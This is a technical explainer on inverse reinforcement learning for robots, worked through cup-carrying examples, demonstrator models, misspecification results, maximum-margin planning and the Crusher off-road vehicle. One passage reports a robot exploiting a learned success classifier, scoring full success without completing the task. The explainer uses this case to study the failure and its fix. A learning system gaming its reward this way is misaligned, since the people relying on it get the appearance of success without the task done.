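# Inverse reinforcement learning from robot demonstrations

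## What it means to infer a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out a reward function that would account for examples of behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each state and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and trains a machine by trial and error to make the sum of these numbers large. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) derived three early algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Control engineers call a nearly identical problem inverse optimal control. They minimize a cost instead of maximizing a reward, and a cost is a reward with its sign flipped.

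Roboticists use inverse reinforcement learning when people can show a task more easily than they can score it. For example, a robot arm on a desk might have to carry a half-full cup past an open laptop and drop it in a bin. A person demonstrates the job several times, taking the cup round the laptop and keeping it upright. To write the reward by hand, she would have to decide how many centimetres of detour are worth one degree of tilt, and how bad a second above the keyboard is compared with either. Few people could name those numbers. In *Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation*, Byravan, Monfort and colleagues (2015) gave a real arm almost the same job, which was to carry a cup of water upright and keep it away from the space above electronic devices. Their demonstrators moved the arm through the motion by hand.

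### The cup job in mathematical terms

The *state* describes the current moment in as much detail as the robot's decisions and reward require. In *Masked IRL* (2025), an arm delivers a coffee mug near a laptop and a person, and the state is 19 numbers that give the position and rotation of the robot's hand, of the table and laptop, and of the person. An *action* is the robot's next command. In a mug-and-plate task from *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), it is four numbers, three for the hand's velocity and one for the gripper.

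The *dynamics* describe how the state changes in response to an action. In symbols, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the robot takes action a in state s. The robot's body enters here as much as its surroundings do, since the same motor command moves a light arm further than a heavy one. A *policy*, π, says which action to take in each state, or with what probability. One attempt at the task leaves behind a *trajectory*, the sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, usually with the actions in between. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

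R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

States, actions, dynamics, reward and discount factor together make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The cup example doesn't quite fit this assumption if the state leaves out how the liquid is moving, because whether the next jerk causes a spill then depends on what happened earlier.

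Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, define the inverse problem as finding the reward that best explains a set of demonstrated trajectories, given a Markov decision process with the reward removed. The classical version assumes the dynamics are fully known. Nobody has an exact model of the dynamics for a real arm pushing real objects, and some methods, including *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), do without one by estimating what they need from sampled trajectories. The inputs are therefore the demonstrations plus either a model of the dynamics or access to the robot.

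The search also needs a form for the reward function. The usual simple choice is a weighted sum of features, R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a), where each φ is a measured property, such as the tilt of the cup, and the weights w are the unknowns. A neural network can replace the sum.

"Best explains" still needs a meaning. If the demonstrator is an expert in the strict sense, with a policy π_E that is optimal for the hidden reward, then that policy must earn at least as much as any other. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the reward R. The condition is

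J(π_E) ≥ J(π) for every policy π.

### Why a high score for the demonstrations is not enough

A reward R that is zero everywhere meets the condition, because every policy earns zero and is therefore optimal, including the expert's. Any other constant reward has the same effect if all attempts last equally long. If an attempt ends when the cup lands in the bin, however, a reward of plus one per second rewards taking longer, and minus one rewards finishing sooner. Ng and Russell called the problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. Constant rewards are the least useful members of that set. Choosing R to give the demonstrations a higher score doesn't help, because a reward of a million in every state does that too.

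The data can establish only that the demonstrations should score higher than something else. Every method therefore needs a *contrast set* of other trajectories that the robot could have produced and that the reward must score lower. Ng and Russell used a similar idea to remove the degeneracy, choosing the reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives.

Some invented numbers for the cup example show how the contrast set works. Every attempt lasts 20 seconds, and the arm waits at the bin if it gets there early. The reward gives 20 points for ending with the cup in the bin and subtracts 1 point for each 10 centimetres of travel and w points for each second above the laptop. There is no discounting, and only w is unknown. The person's route goes round the laptop. A straight line to the bin is shorter but spends three seconds above the laptop, and a third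 route passes over one corner of it.

| Route | Travel | Time above laptop | Return at w = 0 | Return at w = 1.5 | Return at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round the laptop (demonstrated) | 120 cm | 0 s | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Straight across | 80 cm | 3 s | 12 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Over one corner | 100 cm | 1 s | 10 | 8.5 | 7 |

The demonstrated route scores 8 whatever w is, so we can infer something about the weight only by comparing that score with the other two rows. The demonstrated route beats the straight line only if w is above 4/3, and it beats the corner route only if w is above 2.

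The contrast set cannot fix a reward that lacks the right inputs. A trajectory that goes round the laptop with the cup upside down also scores 8, because this reward doesn't measure tilt, and no value of w will make it score lower than the demonstration. The contrast set also cannot show what the demonstrator intended where her behaviour varied. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, discuss a person who carries a coffee cup past a laptop at a different distance each time. The recordings look the same whether she doesn't care about the distance or cares but was too busy keeping the cup level to control it.

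### The two-step loop

Nobody can list every bad way to carry a cup, so most methods let the robot supply the contrast set. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, reduce the family to two steps that alternate until nothing changes:

1. Find out what the current reward makes the robot do.
2. Change the reward so that the demonstrations beat that behaviour.

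When this loop runs on the table, it starts from w = 0. The best route is the straight line, which scores 12 points against the demonstration's 8, so it joins the contrast set. Raising w to 1.5 is enough to put it below the demonstration. The robot then optimizes again and finds the corner route, which scores 8.5 and still beats the demonstration. That route also joins the set, and w rises to 3. In the third round, the best route is the demonstrated one, and the loop stops.

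In the second round, at w = 1.5, the reward was correct about every comparison it had been fitted to, but the robot's optimizer chose a trajectory outside them. A Robohub article, *End to End Deep Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, describes the same problem with a slightly different kind of learned reward, the output of a classifier trained to recognize success. The task was to push a green object onto a red marker. The robot found an odd arm position for which the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0, although the task was not done. The classifier's negative examples had included no failures of that kind. The proposed fix is to use the same loop again, adding new negatives from the robot's own behaviour during training.

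Some methods solve the whole decision problem at each iteration, while others only make a small improvement to the policy. The rule for changing the reward varies even more. All methods share the computational burden of the first step. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that inference requires solving the decision process repeatedly, when solving it even once can be hard. On a grid, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each of the 19 numbers in the mug task into ten levels gives 10¹⁹ states, so robot methods use approximations.

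Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm ends, after a small number of rounds, with a policy that performs close to the expert under the expert's own unknown reward. They added that the algorithm may never recover that reward. A policy that matches the expert's behaviour in the training setting earns what the expert earns there, whichever reward it was trained on. A good policy is therefore weak evidence that the inferred reward is right, which matters because the reward is what someone would want to reuse in another setting.

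### Copying the actions instead

The obvious alternative, *behaviour cloning*, does not infer a reward. It treats the demonstrations as a table of states and the actions taken in them, and trains a policy by supervised learning to reproduce the actions. It needs no dynamics, contrast set or trial and error on the robot. For the cup, it would learn that the person moved left when the hand and laptop were in particular positions.

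The standard weakness of behavioural cloning is *covariate shift*, where the states the robot meets when it runs differ from those in the training data. A small error by a cloned policy puts the hand slightly off the demonstrated path, where the data are thinner and the next error is likely to be larger. After enough errors, the arm reaches a position that no demonstration covered. A learned reward can still rank the options from there. If the hand has drifted towards the laptop and the fitted reward is sound in that region, moving away scores better than continuing, even if no one recorded a recovery. Gammelli and colleagues make the same point with a car crossing a city. A clone learns to turn right at a certain junction, while a learned reward might capture a preference for fast roads with few stop signs, which also applies at junctions the expert never reached.

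Cloning can address drift directly with a procedure called DAgger. The robot runs its current policy, the expert labels the states it visited with the right actions, and training continues on the enlarged dataset. This requires running an unfinished policy on the robot and keeping the expert available. The choice between cloning and inverse reinforcement learning is therefore partly a choice between corrections from a person and corrections from an optimizer working on an inferred reward.

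The other arguments for a reward concern reuse. Arora and Doshi describe it as a succinct statement of preferences and, following Russell, as more transferable than a policy. They argue that even a change in the noise of the dynamics can make a policy useless, while the reward stays valid and the robot can optimize it again. Byravan and colleagues point out that if the obstacles are rearranged, a replayed trajectory will hit them, but a newly planned one with low cost will not.

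How succinct a reward is depends on the form chosen. The toy reward has three numbers, but Rawat and Rust cite a reward for route preferences, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, that has 360 million parameters. Transfer is the more serious claim, and the toy example casts doubt on it. Weights of 3 and 300 both fit the demonstration and send the arm round the laptop. If a shelf on the desk lengthens the way round to 180 centimetres, that route scores 2. With w = 3 the corner route still scores 7, so the arm carries coffee over the keyboard, whereas with w = 300 it takes the long way. The demonstrations don't favour either weight, so "the reward transfers" can only mean that one of the many fitting rewards does.

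However, inferring a reward takes a model or a lot of interaction, and interaction on hardware is slow and can break things. Gammelli and colleagues list costly and unsafe exploration among the reasons for learning from demonstrations, and inverse reinforcement learning brings much of it back. The inferred reward is also another possible source of failure. A cloned policy fails because of its data or its fit, but a robot trained on an inferred reward may fail because the reward is bad or because the optimizer didn't find the behaviour that a good reward favours, and the two can look alike from the outside. A strong optimizer also exploits errors in the reward, as happened with the green-object robot. In principle, cloning looks like the better first choice when demonstrations are plentiful and the robot will stay near them. The case for inferring a reward gets stronger as demonstrations get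 scarcer or conditions less settled, provided the robot can practise.

### In-domain demonstrations

Most of these methods assume that the demonstrations are *in-domain*, meaning that they show the same task, done with the same body, in nearly the same scene as the learner will face. The mug-and-plate task in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* is a typical case. An operator used a keyboard to steer a Franka arm through 15 episodes, or 1,802 recorded steps, and the same kind of arm then had to learn the task. Each episode began with the mug somewhere in an 18-by-18-centimetre square and the plate somewhere in a 20-by-30-centimetre rectangle. Keyboard control and hand-guiding are slower than letting a person pick up the mug herself, but they produce recordings from the robot's own body.

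The assumption matters when the demonstrations are compared with the contrast set. The same reward scores both, so the numbers or images that describe them must mean the same thing. If the demonstrations show a human hand and the robot's attempts show a gripper, a reward that scores only the presence of skin separates the two sets perfectly but gives the robot no information about the cup. The dynamics matter too, because a person can tuck her elbow and slip the cup through a gap that a bulky arm cannot enter. No robot trajectory then matches the demonstration, and the loop may keep adjusting the reward to penalize a difference that the robot cannot remove.

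A changed scene causes fewer problems when fitting the reward than when using it afterwards. The data constrain the reward only in regions that the demonstrations or contrast trajectories visit, and in the mug task both stay inside a workspace of roughly 25 by 54 centimetres. Those 15 episodes therefore don't determine how the reward should rank two ways of reaching a plate on the far side of the room.

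## Choosing the demonstrations, the reward's inputs and a model of the demonstrator

Before fitting a reward, a roboticist has to decide how to record the demonstrations, which measurements the reward can use, and what rule connects the demonstrator's reward to her behaviour. These decisions stay fixed during fitting, so an error in any of them can end up in the learned reward.

### Recording the task

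The most direct way to demonstrate a task is *kinesthetic teaching*, in which a person holds the robot's arm and moves it through the task while the motors cancel the arm's weight. In *teleoperation*, the person steers the arm with a joystick, a virtual-reality controller or tracked hand movements. In *video* demonstrations, a camera films the person doing the task with their own hands.

Teleoperation logs commands that the robot can repeat, along with the states they led to. Kinesthetic teaching logs where the arm went but not the commands, since the controller isn't running. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, recovered the commands by playing each recording back. At every time step, their program commanded the arm to move from its current pose to the recorded one and stored that command as the action. The playback also gave camera images without the person's hands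 in them. This worked for motion through free air but failed for pressing the pump on a bottle of hand sanitizer, because the recording held the hand's position at the bottom of the stroke but not the force behind it. The team had no force sensor, so they played the recording again and added a correction for the shortfall in the first playback. The arm then completed the task, but with jerky actions.

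Video leaves out the most information. It contains no commands, joint angles or forces, and a program has to estimate where things are from a single camera, whose view the person's hand may block. Li and colleagues mention a compromise in which people hold a robot's gripper with a camera on it, so the recorded view matches the one the robot will have later.

The recording method also affects the motion. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach a Franka arm three tasks by hand guidance, joystick and hand gestures. The researchers replayed nearly all of the 168 recordings at least three times. The table gives the share of replays that succeeded and the average length of a demonstration.

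| Task | Hand guidance | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a peg | 88%, 17 s | 99%, 26 s | 93%, 38 s |
| Touching a point with a probe | 83%, 20 s | 80%, 39 s | 72%, 42 s |
| Wrapping a cable | 58%, 24 s | 53%, 65 s | 49%, 75 s |

Joystick paths were segmented because people had to split each motion into separate shifts and turns. Gesture paths wobbled where the gripper needed fine turning. A reward fitted to these recordings could encode such quirks as preferences. The cable took 24 seconds by hand and 65 by joystick, so the same person would seem to mind delay much less when using the joystick. About half of the cable replays also failed, so the recordings are poorly suited to any method that treats every demonstration as expert work.

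To see how the recording method affects learning, Li and colleagues had one person record 100 demonstrations per method for each of three tasks, and trained a cloned policy on each set. Hand guidance gave the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass, but not for the pump task. On the glass task, a mixture of hand-guided and virtual-reality recordings succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 70% for hand guidance alone, a difference of one success in 20 trials. Jerky actions hurt a cloned policy directly, but a reward that scores only states would avoid that problem.

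The number of demonstrations depends on their purpose. Vanc and colleagues usually recorded one per version of a task, because they only wanted to replay it. The cloned policies were trained on 100 per task, while the mug-and-plate robot described earlier learned its reward from 15. The tasks differ too much for these figures to show that inverse reinforcement learning needs fewer demonstrations than cloning.

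### The reward's inputs

A designer can choose the reward's features by hand. Arora and Doshi describe a helicopter reward with 24 features, whose weights were learned from an expert pilot's recorded flights. Hand-chosen features leave few unknowns and make the result readable, but the designer has to think of everything that matters. The designer can instead give a neural network the camera image and let training find the features. The image probably contains the relevant property, but it also contains many irrelevant ones that happen to accompany it, such as a shadow that falls on the desk only during demonstrations.

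When a feature is missing, the learned reward can penalize a correlated one instead. Suppose the cup robot doesn't measure where the laptop is, but does measure how long the hand spends over the middle of the desk, where the laptop stood in every recording. The demonstrated route spends no time there, the straight line five seconds and the corner route three. The points for the bin and for distance are as before, but the reward now takes off v points for each second over the middle. With v = 1 the three routes score 8, 7 and 7. The demonstrated route scores highest, so the fit looks perfect, although the reward penalizes a patch of desk rather than the laptop. If someone then moves the laptop to the side, under the long way round, the scores don't change, so the robot still takes that route and carries coffee over the laptop.

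Recordings with the laptop in different places would help, unlike more recordings of the same layout, because time spent over the middle would no longer distinguish the demonstrations from the alternatives. A single value of v would then fit badly, so the designer could at least tell that something was missing.

The designer also decides whether the reward scores states alone, R(s), or states and actions, R(s, a). A state-only reward can be learned from recordings without actions, including video. A state-action reward can also penalize effort or abrupt commands, but it is affected by any changes the interface made to those commands. For example, joysticks make straight lines easy, so the learned reward might favor straight lines. State-only rewards reduce this risk without removing it, since the path is still straight. Li and colleagues model the interface's effect explicitly, treating each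 recorded action as the person's own choice after the interface has modified it.

### A rule connecting reward and behaviour

Let Q(s, a) be the return a person can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. *Exact optimality*, the strict sense of "expert" from earlier, means that she only ever takes actions with the highest Q:

P(a | s) > 0 only if Q(s, a) = max Q(s, a′) over all actions a′.

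A single slip contradicts this model. The usual replacement is the *noisily rational* or *Boltzmann* model, in which better actions are more likely but worse ones remain possible:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ), where the sum runs over all actions a′.

The temperature λ sets how noisy the demonstrator's choices are. She almost always picks the best action when λ is close to zero, and picks at random when it is very large. Some papers use β for 1/λ. In another common model, *maximum causal entropy*, the demonstrator maximizes her reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random.

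We can illustrate the effect of λ with the cup example by treating the choice of route as one action and using the returns at w = 3 from the earlier table.

| Route | Q | Probability at λ = 1 | Probability at λ = 2 | Probability at λ = 2 with every reward doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round the laptop | 8 | 73% | 59% | 73% |
| Over one corner | 7 | 27% | 36% | 27% |
| Straight across | 3 | 0.5% | 5% | 0.5% |

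Doubling every reward doubles every Q, and doubling λ cancels this, so no amount of behaviour can distinguish a demonstrator from one who cares twice as much and is twice as noisy. A common convention is to set λ to 1, so that the scale of the learned reward also reflects how noisy the demonstrator is. This is harmless when the robot optimizes only the learned reward, because doubling a reward doesn't change which policy is best. The scale matters when someone adds a hand-written term, such as a 5-point penalty for a collision, because the penalty's effect depends on how large the learned rewards are.

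### What these models assume about the person

These models usually assume that the demonstrator pursues one fixed reward, knows the dynamics, sees what the robot sees, acts to earn the reward rather than to teach the robot, and has the same abilities as the robot.

Recordings pooled from several people may mix several rewards. If one person keeps the cup 30 centimetres from the laptop and another keeps it at 5, fitting a single reward with noise may produce a distance that neither of them chose, with the difference between them treated as noise. Paths that fall into separate groups, or weights that differ when fitted to each person separately, are signs of this. A person can also change her mind during a session, which comparing early recordings with late ones can help reveal.

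People also misjudge how the arm will respond. In the study by Li and colleagues, turning over the glass took the arm close to its joint limits, and people who steered it remotely produced widely scattered paths. Vanc and colleagues found that when people repeated a demonstration, later attempts were typically more direct. Overshooting and then correcting, or improving between attempts, suggests that someone is still learning how the arm responds. However, mistaken beliefs can occasionally make the reward easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a hole near two prizes. A rational person keeps away from the hole whatever the prizes are worth, so her behaviour reveals nothing about their value. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger prize, which reveals which one is larger.

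The person may also react to something that the robot's sensors miss, such as coffee starting to slosh. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the Boltzmann formula from this kind of missing information. In this derivation, the person always picks her best option, but her choice looks random because the observer sees only part of what she based it on. The data then show different actions in nearly identical states. Li and colleagues measure this by comparing each action with the average action in the most similar recorded states. A large difference could equally come from clumsiness or mixed goals.

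Someone who knows that a robot will learn from her may exaggerate or repeat movements for its benefit. Her routes are then less efficient than they would be if she were only doing the task.

Finally, the person and the robot may not have the same options. If a joystick moves the arm along one axis at a time, the person can't choose a diagonal, but a robot that can move diagonally will treat it as a route she rejected. With hand guidance, she may have options that the robot lacks, because her muscles supply force that the controller may be unable to produce. Replaying the recordings tests for this directly, because a motion that the robot repeatedly fails to reproduce may be beyond its abilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, cite work by Freedman and colleagues which found that assuming the wrong set of options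 can sometimes be catastrophic for the inference.

### Separating mistakes from preferences

Instead of assuming a noise model, an algorithm might try to learn the person's errors along with her reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that behaviour cannot settle both, even with a preference for simple explanations. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that turns a reward into a policy. Any pair for which p(R) equals her observed policy π fits perfectly. For the cup, these four all do:

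- She wants the laptop dry and plans well.
- She wants the laptop soaked and plans as badly as possible.
- She wants nothing, and her planner gives this policy for every reward.
- She earns a point for each action that π prescribes, and always takes the action that pays most immediately.

More recordings don't help, because even an observer who knew π completely would face the same ambiguity. Preferring the simplest planner-reward pair doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. A program that produces π needs only a little extra code to produce the planner that ignores rewards, or the reward for obeying π, so both pairs are close to the shortest possible. Flipping the sign of the reward and reversing the planner also takes little code, so wanting the laptop soaked is about as simple an explanation as wanting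 it dry. The sensible pair is probably longer than the first two, because it has to specify which of her habits are errors and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the algorithm needs *normative assumptions*, which are premises about what counts as a mistake that observation alone cannot supply.

The weakest step is the claim that the sensible pair is longer, which the paper offers as a conjecture with qualitative support. A description of someone's biases can be long and still be the shortest way to generate her behaviour, if the biases produce it. The argument may also imply that simplicity is useless in physics, which few people believe. A physicist could split the history of the world into laws and starting conditions, and a "law" that lists everything that happened would fit with little extra length. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a companion blog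 post to the paper, points out that two physical theories that always predict the same thing are interchangeable in practice, but two rewards that predict the same behaviour can give a robot opposite goals.

The sign flip is harder to rule out. A simplicity preference makes the flipped pair somewhat less likely because of its extra code, but further observations of her behaviour will not lower its likelihood.

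In a robot laboratory, absurd pairs of planner and reward are easy to exclude. The demonstrator agreed to carry the cup safely, so it is reasonable to assume that she is trying to. This is a normative assumption, but a fairly safe one. Smaller ambiguities remain. If she always tilts the cup at the same bend, her wrist may have reached its limit or she may not mind the tilt. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. The method learns some of the biases, but the starting planner is still an assumption about what her mistakes look like.

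### Which errors a method can tolerate

How much harm a wrong model of the demonstrator does depends on the model and the error. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyzes this for the three standard models, assuming unlimited data so that the model is the only source of error. It examines whether the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true reward and, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

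The exact optimality model tolerates no error. The Boltzmann model tolerates much more. It recovers the correct best policies even if the demonstrator's noise doesn't follow its formula, as long as in every state she takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. To recover the full ranking of policies, the formula must be right except for the value of λ. Maximum causal entropy likewise recovers the full ranking only if nothing is wrong except the weight on its randomness bonus.

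None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. A version of Skalse and Abate's three-state example, with invented numbers, illustrates the problem for the discount factor. An agent can go straight to a goal for 1 point or go through a halfway state for 0 points. Suppose we add 900 points for reaching the halfway state and subtract 1,000 for leaving it. With γ = 0.9, these changes cancel, since 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. The direct route is still better, and the new reward can't be distinguished from the old one by observing behaviour. With γ = 0.89, the detour is worth 900 − 890 = 10 points, which makes it better than the direct route.

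The 2024 paper proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking, contrary to the guess in their 2022 paper. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in reverse. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount factor or dynamics are wrong by any amount, it is impossible to guarantee an error below 0.5.

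These are worst-case results. The example needs two large rewards that nearly cancel, and a designer who uses a few sensible features may rule such reward functions out. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the reward functions in this way, but the restricted set must still contain the true one. Engineers often pick the discount factor for convenience and only approximate a real arm's dynamics. A robot project therefore depends on good restrictions, because the general theory gives no guarantee.

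### Showing and doing

People act differently when they are teaching a task than when they are simply doing it. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Showing versus Doing* with two online experiments of 60 participants each. In one, participants moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and half earned one based on how well a partner could learn the goal from watching them. On the trials that allowed a clear comparison, the teachers took the more revealing route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for those simply doing the task.

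The other experiment had coloured tiles that were either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. Teachers went out of their way to walk over several safe colours, and some looped back and forth across them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for people who were just doing the task. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the reward better from the teachers' paths than from the other group's, even though it assumes that nobody is teaching.

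Extra steps carry no penalty in that grid, but a robot's movements take time. Suppose the person with the cup swings out to 150 centimetres to make her point about the laptop. Her route scores 5 and the ordinary way round scores 8, whatever w is. No value of w explains her choice under exact optimality, and a Boltzmann fit may imply that she is careless or doesn't mind long routes.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, warn against having the robot assume that the demonstrator is teaching. In their example, a robot must learn whether it may walk on grass. A person who is just walking somewhere uses the grass or the pavement equally often if both are allowed, but a teacher would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts undecided and sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes that the person is just walking, it puts the chance that grass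 is forbidden at two in three. If it assumes that the person is teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, and it is wrong if the person just happened to choose the pavement.

Milli and Dragan proved that a robot that wrongly assumes a person is teaching never does better than a "literal" robot that wrongly assumes the person is simply doing the task. The result holds if the robot responds optimally to its model of the person and if teaching helps a literal robot. When they reanalysed the coloured-tile data, the literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not significant. They attribute this to people varying in how much they teach, but letting the robot estimate this for each person made no difference. It is safer to ask people to show the task clearly but fit the reward as if they were simply doing it.

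## Fitting the reward when the robot's dynamics are known

With a model of the dynamics, a planner can compute what the robot would do under any candidate reward, without moving the robot. The clearest case is a vehicle choosing a route on a map, because each road leads to a known junction. Carrying a cup through free air is almost as predictable. The methods below were all designed to use such a planner, and they differ mainly in how they use its output to correct the reward.

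We can apply each method to the same numbers in a smaller version of the cup job. The arm now has three paths to the bin, and a person has recorded ten demonstrations.

| Path | Length | Time above laptop | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 m | 1 s | 2 of 10 |
| Detour | 2 m | 0 s | 7 of 10 |
| Wide detour | 3 m | 0 s | 1 of 10 |

The reward for a path is θ₁ times its length in metres plus θ₂ times the seconds spent above the laptop, without discounting. Every path ends at the bin, so any reward for reaching it is the same for all paths and can be left out. The ten demonstrations average 1.9 metres and 0.2 seconds above the laptop. No useful reward makes all ten optimal, because the three paths have equal rewards only when both weights are zero.

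### Matching average features

Abbeel and Ng sidestep the question of which reward is right. They look for a policy whose features have the same averages as the expert's. Let μ(π) be the discounted sum of features that a policy π collects on average. The weights are constants, so they come outside the average:

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ θ·φ(sₜ)] = θ·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = θ·μ(π)

Two policies with the same μ therefore earn the same return under every reward that is a weighted sum of those features. In the cup example, any policy that averages 1.9 metres and 0.2 seconds earns 1.9θ₁ + 0.2θ₂. That equals the demonstrator's return whether the reward subtracts 1 point or 1,000 for each second above the laptop. If the averages are close but not equal, the returns differ by at most the length of the vector θ times the distance between the two sets of averages.

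The simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms keeps a running point, which is the best mixture of averages found so far:

1. Start with any policy and take its averages as the running point.
2. Set the weights to the expert's averages minus the running point.
3. Plan the best policy for those weights and compute its averages.
4. Move the running point along the line towards the new averages, stopping where it is closest to the expert's.
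5. Repeat from step 2 until the remaining distance is small.

Suppose the cup robot starts with the wide detour, at (3, 0). The first weights are (1.9 − 3, 0.2 − 0) = (−1.1, +0.2), which reward time above the laptop and make the direct path best. The running point moves to (2.04, 0.48), and the next weights are (−0.14, −0.28), which make the detour best. After this second round, the distance to the demonstrator's averages has fallen from 1.12 to 0.12, and the planner has produced all three paths. A final calculation finds the mixture of paths that comes closest to the demonstrator's averages. In this case, a mixture of 20% direct, 70% detour and 10% wide detour matches them exactly.

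A robot that samples its path from this mixture carries coffee over the laptop one time in five, because the demonstrator did. Abbeel and Ng also allow a person to choose one of the policies, so anyone who wants to protect the laptop could choose the one that takes the detour.

Abbeel and Ng's proof also gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, which is about 1,750 for two features, a shortfall of at most a tenth of the largest possible return, and 95% confidence. They needed far less data in their driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles and the algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style. In the "nasty" style, which meant hitting as many cars as possible, the demonstrator was in collision 12% of the time and the learned policy 13%. Lane choice matched less closely, with the learned policy spending 32% of the time in the middle lane and the demonstrator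 47%.

The learned weights are less trustworthy than the learned driving. In another style, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored the other cars, yet the weight on collisions came out slightly positive, which would wrongly suggest a mild preference for crashing. The guarantee about return covers only rewards built from the chosen features. If the true reward also depends on tilt, the policy can fall short by an amount proportional to the part of the reward that the features miss.

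### Maximum-margin planning

Feature matching can end with a mixture of policies, each optimal for a different reward. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) instead fits one set of weights under which the demonstrated path scores higher than every alternative, by a margin that grows with how different the alternative is. A path that strays by a few centimetres need only score slightly worse, while one across the laptop must score much worse.

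For a demonstration τᵢ and any other path τ, let L(τᵢ, τ) measure the difference between them, for instance by counting the places that τ visits and τᵢ does not. The method solves

minimize ½‖θ‖² + C × (average of ζᵢ)

subject to θ·f(τᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ θ·f(τ) + L(τᵢ, τ) for every path τ,

where f(τ) is the vector of total features along a path. Without the first term, the fit could meet any margin simply by multiplying all the weights. The *slack* ζᵢ is the amount by which a demonstration misses its margin, and C sets the penalty for it.

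If the person had recorded only the detour, and L were 1 for both other paths, the detour would have to outscore each of them by at least 1. Beating the wide detour requires θ₁ ≤ −1, and beating the direct path requires θ₂ ≤ θ₁ − 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are (−1, −2), which score the detour at −2 and the other two paths at −3. A designer who considers the direct path twice as bad a mistake as the wide detour might set its L to 2, which changes the weights to (−1, −3). A second above the laptop then counts as much as 3 metres of travel instead of 2, even though the data are the same. The learned weights therefore partly reflect the designer's choice of L as well as the demonstrator's preference.

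Instead of writing out every constraint, Ratliff and colleagues use the two-step loop described earlier, because only the most threatening alternative matters. Each round goes as follows:

1. Add L to the current reward, which gives a bonus to paths unlike the demonstration, and plan the best path.
2. Subtract that path's features from the demonstration's.
3. Move the weights a little in the direction of the difference, and shrink them slightly.

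If the planned path spends more time above the laptop than the demonstrated one, step 3 lowers θ₂. Because of the bonus, the updates continue even after the demonstration has a slightly higher reward than the other paths, until the difference reaches the full margin.

Ratliff and colleagues tried this on satellite images with a single demonstrated path for each behaviour. One path followed a road and another kept to the trees. In a separate region, the planner followed roads when using costs learned from the first path and kept to the trees when using costs learned from the second. On laser scans from a helicopter, they also compared the method with a classifier that predicted the next move directly, a form of behaviour cloning. The classifier typically predicted 70% to 85% of moves correctly, but its complete paths matched the demonstrations poorly.

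### Crusher, a field deployment

In *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) used maximum-margin planning in the field on Crusher, an off-road vehicle built to drive itself through ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. The planner needed a cost for every patch of ground, and engineers had been setting those costs by hand. To replace this hand-tuning, experts drew example routes on overhead images.

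A weighted sum was too simple for terrain, so the team used a version called LEARCH that allows non-linear costs. In each round, the program lists the kinds of ground that the planned route crosses more often than the expert's, and the kinds it crosses less often. It fits a small regression with positive targets for the first group and negative targets for the second, then multiplies the existing cost by the exponential of the regression's output. The exponential keeps the costs positive, as route planners require, and the regression also changes the cost of similar ground elsewhere on the map.

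The team compared a learned map with a hand-engineered one over about 60 square kilometres. The test routes came from a team member who had not worked directly on the overhead cost maps. By the team's measure of path difference, routes planned on the learned map differed from the test routes 23% less than those planned on the hand-engineered map. Learned maps became the default in 2007 and 2008. Crusher used them to drive more than 600 kilometres under the project sponsor's monitoring, on courses of up to 20 kilometres at sites across the continental United States.

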